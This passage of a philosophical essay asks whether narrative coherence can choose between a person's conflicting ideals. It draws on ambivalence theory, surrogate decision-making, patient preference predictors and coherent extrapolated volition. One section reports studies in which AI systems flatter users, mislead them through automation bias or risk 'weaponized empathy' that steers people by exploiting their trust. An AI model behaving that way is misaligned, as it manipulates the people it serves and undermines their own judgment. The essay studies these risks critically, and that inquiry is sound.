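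Van Gils sets his own limit on change. Someone who changed all her commitments every year would not really have any, because being a parent or a doctor takes years of acting like one. Goldie says people cannot replace their deep values as they replace a mobile phone. But Nadia, who is 41 and considering one large change, is well within that limit.

### Stories that listeners already know

The friend's raters are influenced by master narratives, and a familiar plot can seem more coherent than an unfamiliar one that is equally well explained. The psychologists Kate McLean and Moin Syed argue that people learn from these narratives what a good life looks like in their culture, and rarely notice them until someone's life doesn't follow one. That person then has to explain why her life is different.

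Listeners supply missing causes themselves when they recognise a story. Nadia's colleagues know the story of the devoted doctor, so if the friend tells them that she stayed on the ward until she retired, they will not ask why. Her mother's neighbours know the story of the daughter who comes home, and they will not ask why she did. Each group might therefore give the life it recognises a 3 for causal explanation. But if a son left a hospital job to teach small children, the same neighbours might want to know what had gone wrong.

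The bias could also favor people whose lives depart from the usual story. They have often had to explain why, so they may have a fuller account ready, and a rater who counts explicit causes would score them higher. In either case, the score partly measures what listeners expect. The friend could recruit raters from several places, but the average would then depend on which places he chose.

Hilde Lindemann, who earlier wrote as Hilde Nelson, is more concerned with the harm that master narratives do. She argues that some of them portray the members of a group as less capable or less worthy of respect than others, and that the members may come to see themselves that way. She describes nurses whom the doctors at their hospital regarded as motherly rather than skilled. The nurses resisted by telling one another about their expert work, and Lindemann calls stories used this way counterstories.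 A rater who had absorbed the doctors' view might find it coherent for a nurse to spend her career comforting patients but puzzling for her to run a clinic.

The rule is hardest on people whose lives fit no stock story. Van Gils describes a woman from a devout family who discovers she is a lesbian. She accepts both her faith and her sexuality as her own and is unwilling to give up either. Her relatives know stories about daughters who keep the faith and marry, and her school friends know stories about people who leave a strict religion and feel free. Both groups might score a familiar life above the one she wants, in which she keeps both and lives with the tension between them.

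### Where the writer stops

Camp's point that a story's ending determines which earlier events belong in it also applies to the friend. He has to end each continuation somewhere, and each will seem more coherent because its ending lets him leave out some events.

He can partly correct this by listing the twenty most important events of Nadia's life and requiring both stories to account for all of them. The doctor's story would then have to explain why she kept going back to the school, and the teacher's story why she kept leaving it.

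Nobody can draw up such a list for the future. The village got a new road in 2026. Suppose the authorities close the school three years later because a bus can now take the children to town. Nadia's homecoming would then end with an empty classroom. The friend might cut the rating for theme from 3 to 1, lowering the teacher's total from 8 to 6, but the hospital might just as easily close the ward.

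The friend could write many continuations for each ideal, estimate how likely each one is, and average their scores. This would be a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but once he has the estimates he no longer needs the scores. The closure matters because the children would lose their school and Nadia would lose her work, and it would matter just as much if it made an excellent ending.

### What coherence can rule out

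The friend can also use his method more modestly, to discard bad answers without ranking the good ones. Van Gils discusses a proposal of this kind by Catriona Mackenzie, who thinks that people need to imagine their possible futures but are easily carried away by what they imagine. She suggests testing an imagined future against one's body, memories, culture and present practical identities. Someone without athletic talent, for example, should not plan her life around the Olympic Games.

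Suppose Nadia also daydreamed about becoming a concert pianist, although she has never learned to play. The friend could find no plausible steps from her work on the ward to a concert career, and he would be right to discard that future. Her futures as a doctor and as a teacher would both pass the test, because she has already done both jobs well.

Van Gils thinks that even this test is too strict if it requires a new identity to fit someone's current personality. A school leaver choosing what to study may be moved by her parents' advice, a person she admires, or an ideal she came across last month. His objection is good, but a weaker version of the test can avoid it. The friend should discard futures that contradict the facts, or that Nadia could not reach from where she is, and keep those that are merely unlike her past.

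Passing the test does not show that a life is good. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, discusses Ms A, a patient whom the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes. Ms A was skilled at stepping back, reflecting on what had happened to her, and judging it disappointing. More reflection did not help, because the disappointment had already shaped how she reflected. Her story would score very well for theme. Brunning concludes that people can have highly organised desires and suffer because of how those desires are organised.

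Defenders can also say that if two futures pass the test with the same score, Nadia may choose one, and her choice makes that story hers. Velleman leaves room for this when he says that a story can have several possible turns, none of which it has to take in order to be true. On this view, the tie at 8 is not a problem, because it means only that the decision is up to her.

Susan Wolf describes an extreme case in which a woman must decide whether to hide her son from the police after he has committed a crime. If they catch him, he will suffer gravely, and if they don't, an innocent man will go to prison. Wolf calls this a problem of radical choice, in which the mother must decide who she is going to be. Van Gils agrees that the mother has to decide but doubts that she must do so without any grounds, since she can imagine each course vividly, notice how she responds, and let those responses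 inform her.

This is the best defence of the idea that people author their own lives, and Nadia could certainly use it. But the story was supposed to guide her choice. On this defence, she would choose first, on whatever grounds she had, and the more coherent story would come afterwards.

### Acting without unity

Frankfurt would want Nadia to resolve the conflict. He contrasts ambivalence with what he calls wholeheartedness, which a person achieves when she is clear about which side of a conflict she is on. The other wish need not weaken. Nadia could be wholehearted about the ward and still miss the children every June. Frankfurt thinks that until she takes a side, she will keep undermining her own efforts and will betray part of herself whatever she does. His example is Agamemnon, who believes that as a commander he must sacrifice his daughter, but as a father cannot bear to.

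Korsgaard worries that a person without a stable principle loses control of her actions. Van Gils gives the example of a student who stops studying to go to a party because that is what she most wants at the time. At the party she becomes afraid of failing the exam, so she goes home to study, and then she wants to be at the party again. By morning she has neither enjoyed herself nor learned anything.

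The student does badly because she cannot keep to any plan. Someone with two lasting commitments need not have that problem. Van Gils thinks Korsgaard overlooks this because she asks for two different kinds of unity at once. In his view, a person's capacities for wanting, deciding and acting have to work together for her to do anything that counts as her own action, but her practical identities do not have to agree. He adds that someone who forces them to agree may hide one of them from herself and so have less control over it.

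Velleman drew a similar lesson from Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. In Velleman's view, the effort to disown the hatred made him ill. Brunning gives Frankfurt's answer that the man could have admitted his hatred and still taken a firm stand against it. This is a fair answer, and it means wholeheartedness does not have to involve repression.

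Taking a stand may still change less than a person hopes. White's main example is Samantha, who resolves to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong, then catches herself doing it again. White distinguishes how people think of themselves from how the world looks to them, and argues that the two can fail to match while someone is trying to change. Nadia might sincerely call herself a teacher and still notice first that the old man at the bus stop has blue lips.

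Brunning doubts that conflict between commitments generally prevents people from acting. He relies on an argument by the philosopher Patricia Marino about a woman who wants both to bring up her children at home and to have a career outside it. She could not have everything she wants in any possible world. Another woman might want two things that conflict only because of her circumstances, such as living in a town with no nursery. Both women face the same problem from day to day, since each can do only one thing at a time, and both can set priorities in the same way. If conflict by itself made people unable to act, almost nobody could act, because almost everyone cares about things that conflict.

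So it matters less than it first seemed whether Nadia's ideals conflict by nature or only because of where the hospital is. Marino thinks that knowing a conflict is unavoidable may even be a comfort, since it means the person has not been unlucky. Brunning likes the argument but expects it to comfort only some people.

He also rejects Frankfurt's charge that ambivalent people betray themselves. Hesitation can stop someone from making a promise she would later break, and a habitually rash person might wholeheartedly wish she were more ambivalent. To Frankfurt's complaint that such people greedily want things both ways, Brunning replies that they may simply see the value of both. He does think one kind, which he calls obstructive ambivalence, is harmful. Something has gone wrong with the person's ability to be moved by her own desires, and she is dissatisfied and cannot easily think her way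 out. Nadia does not fit this description, because she works well in both places.

Brunning would keep the word "integration" but use it for the ability to tolerate difficult states of mind and take an active part as one's mind changes. A person can be integrated in this sense even if her commitments conflict.

Van Gils describes two ways of acting on such a conflict. One is what Hili Razinsky calls a compromise action, in which someone serves both commitments at once but neither fully. A parent whose work meeting falls on the same evening as her child's school performance might go to each for an hour and wish she had stayed longer at both. The other is to take turns. A parent who misses one performance to deal with a crisis at work has not stopped caring about her child, because a lasting commitment can survive some neglect.

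Logi Gunnarsson's illustration of taking turns is less persuasive. He imagines an undercover FBI agent, Brasco, who comes to share the values of the mafia family he has infiltrated. Gunnarsson suggests that Brasco could live as an agent in Los Angeles during the week and as a mobster in Berlin at weekends. Brasco might manage this, but he would be robbing people in Berlin. A person can find a way to live with two commitments and still be wrong to keep one of them. Nadia's case is easier because both of her commitments are good for other people.

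Nadia has been taking turns for six years, and her case shows both a benefit and a drawback of the method. She has kept both of her practical identities, but she has realised neither self-ideal. Her ideals are to be a doctor who never leaves her post and a teacher who has really gone home, yet she leaves the post every June and home every September.

She could include the conflict in her life story. The philosopher Thomas Schramme proposes that an ambivalent person look through her past for the sources of her divided feelings, so that she can understand being torn as part of who she is. She might even come to prefer being torn, if being wholehearted would mean being shallow about something complicated. Van Gils thinks that this makes ambivalence less painful but does not help anyone decide what to do next.

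Schramme's proposal also raises a problem for the friend's rule. Suppose the friend writes a third continuation, in which Nadia goes on dividing her year until she retires and can explain exactly why she never chose. He might reasonably give it 3 each for order, causal explanation and theme. Its total of 9 would beat both lives that scored 8. It would also win, by 12 to 11, if he doubled the score for causal explanation or theme. Under the rule, Nadia should then live in a way that fulfils neither of the ideals the friend was trying to choose between.

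### Finding out by trying

Van Gils recommends the Exploration Ideal instead of unity, under which a torn person aims to learn about herself. He assumes that people often cannot predict how they will respond to living in a certain way, and that they can learn something about what they value and can manage from responses such as pleasure, exhaustion or unexpected reluctance. A person can therefore act before she is sure who she wants to be, and find out partly by acting. She can explore whether the conflict is really part of who she is and, if it is, which ways of living with it suit her.

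His main example is Anne, who is about 30 and close to finishing a doctorate in chemistry. She is worn out and has begun to read and invent fantasy stories again, as she did when she was young. She suspects some of her longing for a different life comes from long hours in the laboratory. She also remembers how pleased she was when a journal accepted her paper. One day she feels certain she wants to continue in research, and the next she wonders whether this is only stubbornness after ten years of effort.

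Anne makes a plan that does not require her to know which career she prefers. She will do a short internship at a journal in her field, take an evening writing course, and apply for research jobs to see whether an offer feels like good news or a burden. She may end up preferring one career. She may also find that she loves both, stay in science, write when she can, and remain somewhat dissatisfied. Van Gils would count either result as a success if Anne could live with it contentedly.

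Van Gils warns that exploring can go wrong. Some people decide in advance what they ought to feel and ignore everything else. Others see so many possibilities that they never commit to any, or treat every passing mood as a discovery. He therefore wants a person to question her responses and judge them in light of her practical identities.

That advice is harder to follow for someone whose practical identities conflict. Suppose Nadia is tired and short-tempered by the end of August. As a doctor she may take this as a sign that she misses the ward, and as a teacher she may think she dreads leaving the children. Her tiredness is evidence, but she has to interpret it from one of the standpoints she is trying to choose between. She has already had six summers, and one more is unlikely to settle the matter.

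Exploring will help her most where she knows least, and she has never taught through a winter. Like Camp's idea of a game, van Gils's ideal gives her a reason to try it. It also gives her a reason to pay attention from the moment she asks for leave. If the hospital agreed at once, she might be relieved, or hurt that it could spare her. If it refused, she would have to imagine both lives as honestly as she could, as Wolf's mother does, and she would know the teaching life only from her summers.

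## Continuing another person's story

A patient in a coma can't learn more about herself, as Nadia can by teaching through a winter, so relatives and doctors often have to work out what the patient would want. Researchers have measured how often relatives get this right. These studies are the closest thing to a test of the friend's plan to choose for Nadia by continuing her story.

### What she would have chosen

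*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. Doctors revive her, but the lack of oxygen has badly damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never wrote an advance directive saying which treatments she would accept, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

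The usual rule for her family is substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate (the person who decides for the patient) to choose as she would if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two elements of this rule, a question about what S would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to and a moral claim that her family ought to act on the answer. The question is about S as she was, with whatever prejudices and blind spots she had, not a wiser S.

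The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox order of priority in which a directive comes first, then substituted judgment, where a surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient to judge that, the surrogate does what is best for her. This is also the only option for someone who has never been able to make such decisions, because she has no earlier outlook to go by.

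The rule works badly for a patient who was torn. Suppose S once told her husband that she would hate to live on tubes, and once told her parents that nobody should give up on a life. If she meant both, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen, and her husband and her parents may each be right about part of her.

### The surrogate as storyteller

Some philosophers object to advance directives because the patient may no longer be the person who signed. If being the same person over time depends on psychological continuity, the brain damage that brings a directive into force may also mean that the signer no longer exists. Blustein (1999), in *Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story*, grants this objection some force when the question is what makes someone the same person over time. He then turns to the kind of identity Schechtman is interested in, which consists of what someone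 cares about and stands for. In his view, a surrogate should choose as if continuing the life story of a patient who can no longer continue it herself.

Kuczewski (1999) connects this idea with substituted judgment in *Narrative Views of Personal Identity and Substituted Judgment in Surrogate Decision Making*, a commentary on Blustein. A narrative version of the rule lets a surrogate use more kinds of evidence. On the ordinary version, the best evidence about S would be something she said about tube feeding. A surrogate who follows her life story can also consider how she made other decisions, what risks she took, whom she relied on and what she believed. He weighs all of this together, without giving any part automatic priority. This is an advantage because most people never discuss tube feeding with anyone.

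But the narrative version does not settle the dispute in S's family. Her husband could tell a story about an independent woman who left home at 17 and hated needing help. Her parents could tell one about a woman who visited her grandmother every Sunday, long after her grandmother had stopped recognising her. If both stories fit the facts, the family has the same problem as Nadia's friend, except that S cannot correct anybody, while Nadia can read her friend's two endings and object that neither sounds like her.

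Continuing the story does not by itself answer the objection about identity. If the patient really were someone else, it is hard to see why she should have to live out the end of another woman's story. Blustein's proposal is more persuasive if the patient is the same human being throughout and the only doubt is which of her values should guide her care.

### The earlier self and the present one

That doubt is greatest in dementia, where a patient may still have wishes of her own. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described the best-known case, a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo. She painted the same picture day after day and seemed to enjoy a book she could not follow. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

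In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, who has Alzheimer's, signed a document while still well, refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had the disease. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thinks doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as Margo's interest in enjoying her painting, from critical interests, which concern whether her life goes well by her own standards. He thinks people value autonomy because it lets them give their lives a character of their own. They care how life ends as a playwright cares about the last scene, because the end affects the whole. Margo can no longer consider her life as a whole, so Dworkin gives authority to the decision she made when she could.

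Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and have no view of its overall character, so Dworkin's argument hardly applies to them. Strawson makes a similar point. Dresser also doubts that healthy people know enough about dementia to bind themselves years ahead to choices they will later be unable to reconsider. Margo is content now, and Dresser thinks her doctors should give that more weight.

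In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's still have values, not merely pleasures. On her account, a person who values something must think it would be a mistake not to care about it, but need not grasp the story of their whole life. One of her examples is Dr B, a patient who was proud to help with a research project because he thought it important, and who dismissed the games at his day centre as filling time. Even if Dr B had forgotten most of his career, he could still have been right that somebody should take his opinion of the project seriously.

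Jaworska's argument is the best answer to Dworkin for patients like Dr B. It doesn't apply to S, who as far as anyone can tell values nothing now, and it may not apply to Margo if she only enjoys things. Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, goes further than Jaworska and holds that following a directive is morally problematic even if the same person survives the dementia, because it overrides the patient's present autonomy. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends a position between the two sides. Jeff McMahan thinks that a person's life as a whole matters less when the ties that give her reason to care about her own future weaken. If he is right, a directive should gradually lose authority as those ties weaken.

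Narrative coherence would nearly always support the earlier self here. Suppose Nadia, a doctor, signs a directive like Margo's at 45 because she cannot bear the thought of no longer recognising her patients. At 80 she has dementia, lives in the village, and spends her mornings listening happily to the children in the playground. Decades of events support the story of a proud doctor who refuses to end like this, and only a few months support the story of the woman by the playground, so the friend's method would again favour the older commitment.

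### What relatives get right

A patient in a coma can't say whether her family guessed her wishes correctly, so researchers usually ask healthy people what they would want in an imagined illness and ask their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers, in which relatives predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent for studies of conditions that affect the mind, with results from 33 to 100 per cent.

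These figures may make relatives look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who were asked about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 76.5 per cent of the time overall. They were right 96 per cent of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Answering "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The paper also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for such lopsided answers and is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict. It ranged from slightly below zero to 0.18. So the surrogates mostly knew what patients want in general, whereas substituted judgment requires them to know what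 their own patient wants.

Perhaps relatives are better at judging the whole person than at predicting choices about single treatments, as the narrative version of the rule assumes. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, tested this with 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Riyadh: 30 married couples, 30 parent-child pairs and 30 sibling pairs. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life by priority, then sorted them again as they thought their relative would.

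The predictions matched the predictor's own ranking much more closely than the relative's, with average correlations of 0.68 and 0.42. The second figure fell to 0.26 after Hammami and colleagues adjusted for views the two people shared. Yet participants rated their confidence as surrogates at 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4. Spouses were the most confident and siblings the least, but siblings' predictions matched their relative's general outlook most often.

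This is the most direct evidence against the idea that family members know the story even when they don't know the details. But a ranking of priorities is a poor substitute for a life story, and the participants, who averaged 35 and were mostly in good health, may have thought little about dying. Still, it shows how a surrogate can go wrong without noticing. If Nadia's mother had to decide for her, she might fill each gap in the story with what she would have wanted herself, and feel sure she was remembering what her daughter wanted.

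Relatives also make mistakes in a consistent direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88 per cent of patients but only 65 per cent of family members counted independence in daily life among the patient's priorities. For prolonging life, the figures were 37 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of family members. A daughter who wants more time with her mother can easily believe that her mother wants it too.

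The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In a 1994 study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such conversations made little difference except that fewer surrogates said they didn't know. Anyone's accuracy is also limited because, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

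### A model of one patient

Since relatives partly guess from what people generally want, a computer might do that part better. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. They would survey many people about treatment, find how the answers varied with age, sex, religion and so on, and use the pattern to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Critics replied that relying on such an estimate, even an accurate one, would mean treating S as a typical woman of 26 and ignoring her own reasons.

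In 2024 Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version to meet this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model on S's own writing, such as emails, blog posts and answers to medical questionnaires, and perhaps on her health records. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of texts so that its output reflects them. A predictor built on surveys might indicate that most women like S would refuse further feeding, while one built on her own words might indicate that she would want it. The model would also estimate how certain she was and how much she would have wanted her family to decide. When Earp and colleagues wrote, nobody had built such a system, and the evidence mostly concerned style. For example, a model fine-tuned on Daniel Dennett's writings had convincingly imitated his answers to new questions.

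Starke and colleagues (2025) have since tested something simpler in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model on demographic facts, one on information that health records would probably contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent. Comparing the models with partners on the same question is a fair test, and the result is good evidence that a predictor could help families. But these models predict the answer to one yes-or-no question from survey responses, and don't use a person's own words or life story.

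The full proposal was still untested in April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they were working on a prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which a language model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. In October 2025, Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reported that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate, though a researcher was taking the first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle.

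Starke and another critic, Ralf Jox, had objected that respecting a patient requires grasping her personal reasoning, which depends on "rich relational and narrative experience of the person". Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what understanding involves, and that some preferences never came from reasoning. They could also point to the Riyadh study, where relatives had plenty of that experience and still mostly predicted their own preferences. But a model could make a similar mistake, because where S wrote nothing relevant, it would have to fill the gap from the writing of millions of other people.

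*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states its criticism of the personalised predictor, or P4, in its title. It is easy to see how the dilemma could arise. If S had written clearly about tube feeding, her family could read what she wrote, and if she had written nothing relevant, the model would have little to learn from. The proposal is most useful between these extremes, when a person's views are scattered through thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But if the patient was torn, her family would need to know whether an estimate of 55 per cent meant that the model had too little evidence or that it had plenty and she was divided.

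In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a tool that predicts patients' preferences, although surrogates in the study thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

Earp and colleagues also report a suggestion from two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that avoids much of the difficulty. The model could draft an advance directive for the person to correct while she is still well. If S had read a draft saying that she would refuse tube feeding, she could have crossed that out, or realised that she had never made up her mind and told her husband so.

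### Hearing about oneself from a chatbot

A draft of this kind would describe a person to herself, and researchers have begun to study how people respond to such descriptions. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day for about a month, sending it 159 messages on average. Nobody had told Day to ask about values. A language model then used each person's chats to fill in a standard 57-item values questionnaire as that person would. The participants had already completed it themselves.

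On a six-point scale, the model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Two sets of random answers would match about 17 per cent of the time and come within one point about 44 per cent of the time, so the model did modestly better than chance. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. Even so, 13 of the 20 were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so other people might be less easily convinced.

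Some of the errors are informative. Participants in this table rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

| What matters to the person | Own rating | Model's rating | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being wealthy | 5 | 2 | He had mentioned a cheap but good kebab |
| Living in a secure, stable country | 5 | 2 | The subject had not come up |
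| Never being shamed | 3 | 6 | She had joked about being embarrassed to exist |
| Having power over what people do | 2 | 5 | He enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot |

The kebab is an invented link, much like the storyteller's "because" in Nadia's homecoming story. The mistake about the secure country comes from reading silence as indifference. Nadia rarely mentions the school between October and May, when she is busy on the ward. A model given only her winter messages might infer that teaching means little to her, and one given only her July messages might infer that it means a lot.

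The model's scores were sometimes more accurate than the participants' own. One woman had rated herself as caring strongly about nature but accepted the model's low score because she did little about it. Another realised she had misread several questions. An outsider can notice what someone avoids admitting, which is one reason people talk to friends and therapists.

Designers of technology have long asked how far such an outsider discovers a self and how far it helps to make one. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, identifies six ways of picturing the self and places relations between people and AI systems on a scale from separate to merged. It also notes that fitness and mood trackers promised to reveal their users' true selves but often made them anxious and self-critical. The chatbot study has a similar aim, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge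 its danger. A model that talks with someone during her exams may record a temporary state as a lasting trait, and she may then begin to behave as the record describes.

### Flattery, and a story that fits too well

A wrong description is easier to accept when it is pleasant. Yun and colleagues had AI characters answer questions on each participant's behalf, one of them using values chosen at random. Participants generally recognised that character's answers as unlike them, but some gave it middling marks because its answers were "nice" or vague enough to suit anyone. A system built to win Nadia's approval could tell her that she cares deeply about people. She would approve less if it suggested that she enjoys the school partly because the children admire her more than her colleagues do.

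Designers may also decide in advance which way a story should go. *Reframe Your Life Story* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) presents a system that imitates a narrative therapist, who helps clients replace a damaging story about themselves with a more hopeful one. A language model first judges which of four stages the conversation has reached: building trust, separating the client from the problem, writing a new story, or reconnecting her with important relationships. It then decides how deeply to probe, looks up five similar replies by expert therapists, and writes its own. In tests with 260 simulated clients and 230 human participants, the system outperformed ordinary language models and nearly doubled the most advanced "innovative moments", in which clients speak as if they have changed.

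Psychotherapy research associates such moments with better outcomes, so counting them is reasonable. But a client can produce them by adopting the story she is offered, and the count doesn't show whether that story is true of her. One of the advanced moments is affirming one's own needs, illustrated by a client who wants to live for herself rather than for other people's expectations. Someone who can never refuse a request may need exactly that. Suppose, however, that Nadia told the system that the ward wouldn't let her leave. If the system treated her loyalty as the problem, it would count "I'm going home, for my own sake" as progress and might miss that she had sincerely wanted to be a doctor who never leaves.

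Kommers and colleagues try to avoid this by giving the person control of the telling. Their system shows her several retellings of her story in the style of famous books, including *Pride and Prejudice*. She can ask for changes and see the rules that produced each version, and at the end she rewrites the story in her own words. Even with this control, people's second versions were more positive on average than their first. They also contained more sadness and anger, which suggests that the system did more than cheer people up. Without a comparison group, though, it is unclear how much of the change came from the retellings and how much from writing the story twice.

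People may also adopt a story because it comes with reasons. The participant who had rated a secure country at 5 read the model's explanation, roughly that he never thought about the subject, and decided it was "really true". He had given the opposite answer, and his only new evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the matter to a chatbot. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and report that several participants noticed it in themselves as it was happening. This is consistent with the experiments in which people's political views moved towards answers they had never given. Yun, Taranova and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system that seems to understand someone uses her trust to steer her.

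This weakens an obvious safeguard, the person's ability to reject a story about them. A surrogate's story about S can go wrong because S cannot reject it. Nadia could reject a model's story, but reading it may lead her to agree with it. To reduce this risk, Yun and colleagues suggest that a system should ask for the person's own view first, show the passages it relied on, and give reasons against its conclusion as well as for it. Nadia could do the first part herself by writing down which job she would take before reading what a model, or her friend, had concluded. She could then at least see whether the story had changed her mind.

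## Narrative coherence as a rule for extrapolating values

If a chatbot can estimate what Nadia values now, a more capable system might estimate what she would value after years of learning and reflection. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known proposal for such a system. It has no rule for choosing between Nadia's two ideals, so a defender of life stories could propose narrative coherence as one.

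### What the proposal asks

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In principle, it would model each person's mind and predict how her opinions would change if she gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or matured for fifty years in other people's company. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, since the AI would first determine what procedure people would want it to follow instead.

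Besides spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), Yudkowsky measures distance, or how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. If the school were about to close, for example, Nadia would see at once why she should not resign to teach there. At a medium distance, the conclusion would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. For example, she might come to think that a good doctor makes herself replaceable. At a long distance, she could not understand the wish at all.

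Nadia would miss the school if she stayed and the ward if she left, so she would seem to have a lot of muddle. But unlike Yudkowsky's banana eater, she doesn't contradict herself. She thinks both lives are good, and it is reasonable to regret losing either. A system that treated her regret as confusion would try to correct it even though it isn't a mistake.

"Coherent" in Yudkowsky's title means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, not that each person's life makes sense as a story. The wishes must be clear and predictable, and few others may strongly disagree. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm, clear wish shared by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one shared by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky hoped for agreement partly because hatreds tend to cancel out, as when two peoples hate each other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up.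 Coherent life stories don't guarantee this agreement, since two generals on opposite sides could each have one and still want incompatible things. They aren't required for it either, since someone whose life makes no sense as a story could add to the agreement by wanting what her neighbours want.

An adviser, whether a friend or an AI system, could apply this idea to one person by treating Nadia the doctor and Nadia the teacher as two voters. They would agree on a good deal, such as wanting work that other people depend on and not wanting an office job in a third town. But they would disagree about where to spend the winter, which is the one question Nadia needs answered.

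Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to use narrative coherence to fill that gap, although it could. He allows designers to try a few plausible definitions of what people want if the first produces no agreement, but not to force agreement by answering some other question. Asking which of two lives makes the better story is different from asking what Nadia wants, unless one of the things she wants is a life that makes a good story.

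### Whose story is the measure

The clause about the people we wish we were adds another difficulty, because who Nadia wishes she were depends on the story she tells now. For example, she might wish to go home partly to make up for having looked down on the village at 18. Suppose her old letters show that she never looked down on it and left only because her mother insisted. A better-informed Nadia would tell a different story, with nothing to make up for, and might no longer wish to be the teacher who went home.

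The result can therefore depend on the order in which the adviser makes the changes. If he gives Nadia the letters first and then asks who she wishes to be, she may no longer wish to be the devoted teacher. If he first imagines her as that teacher and then gives her the letters, she may shrug them off and say she is staying for the children. Yudkowsky knew that order could matter and was willing to try a second order if the first failed to produce agreement. A reader commenting on the online post *CEV* argued that the clause brings in wishes people form far from practical constraints, which diverge widely. "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes," the reader wrote, and suggested finding the agreement first and extrapolating afterwards. Nadia would then settle the conflict while still believing a false account of why she left.

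Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to begin with the person as she is. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," he writes, and he thinks the same of "wiser". A system can work out how Nadia would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then get a better definition from that Nadia, and so on, while tracking how far each version is from the present one. This avoids the circularity, but the present Nadia has two pictures of who she wishes to be, and each could start its own series of improvements.

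In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this problem is general. He examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealization, such as acquiring full information. The view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about what to value. But it has to specify a process, and Carlsmith doubts that any one process is privileged. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot smarter and check the slot to confirm that the goal had not changed. People have no such slot, so nobody can check whether a process has clarified Nadia's values or replaced them.

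Full information won't settle the matter. The order in which a person learns things may matter, because what she reads and whom she meets early on can change what she makes of the rest. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows the novel would convert her may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would regard it as an insight. If knowing some facts cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake, it is hard to see why knowing all of them would.

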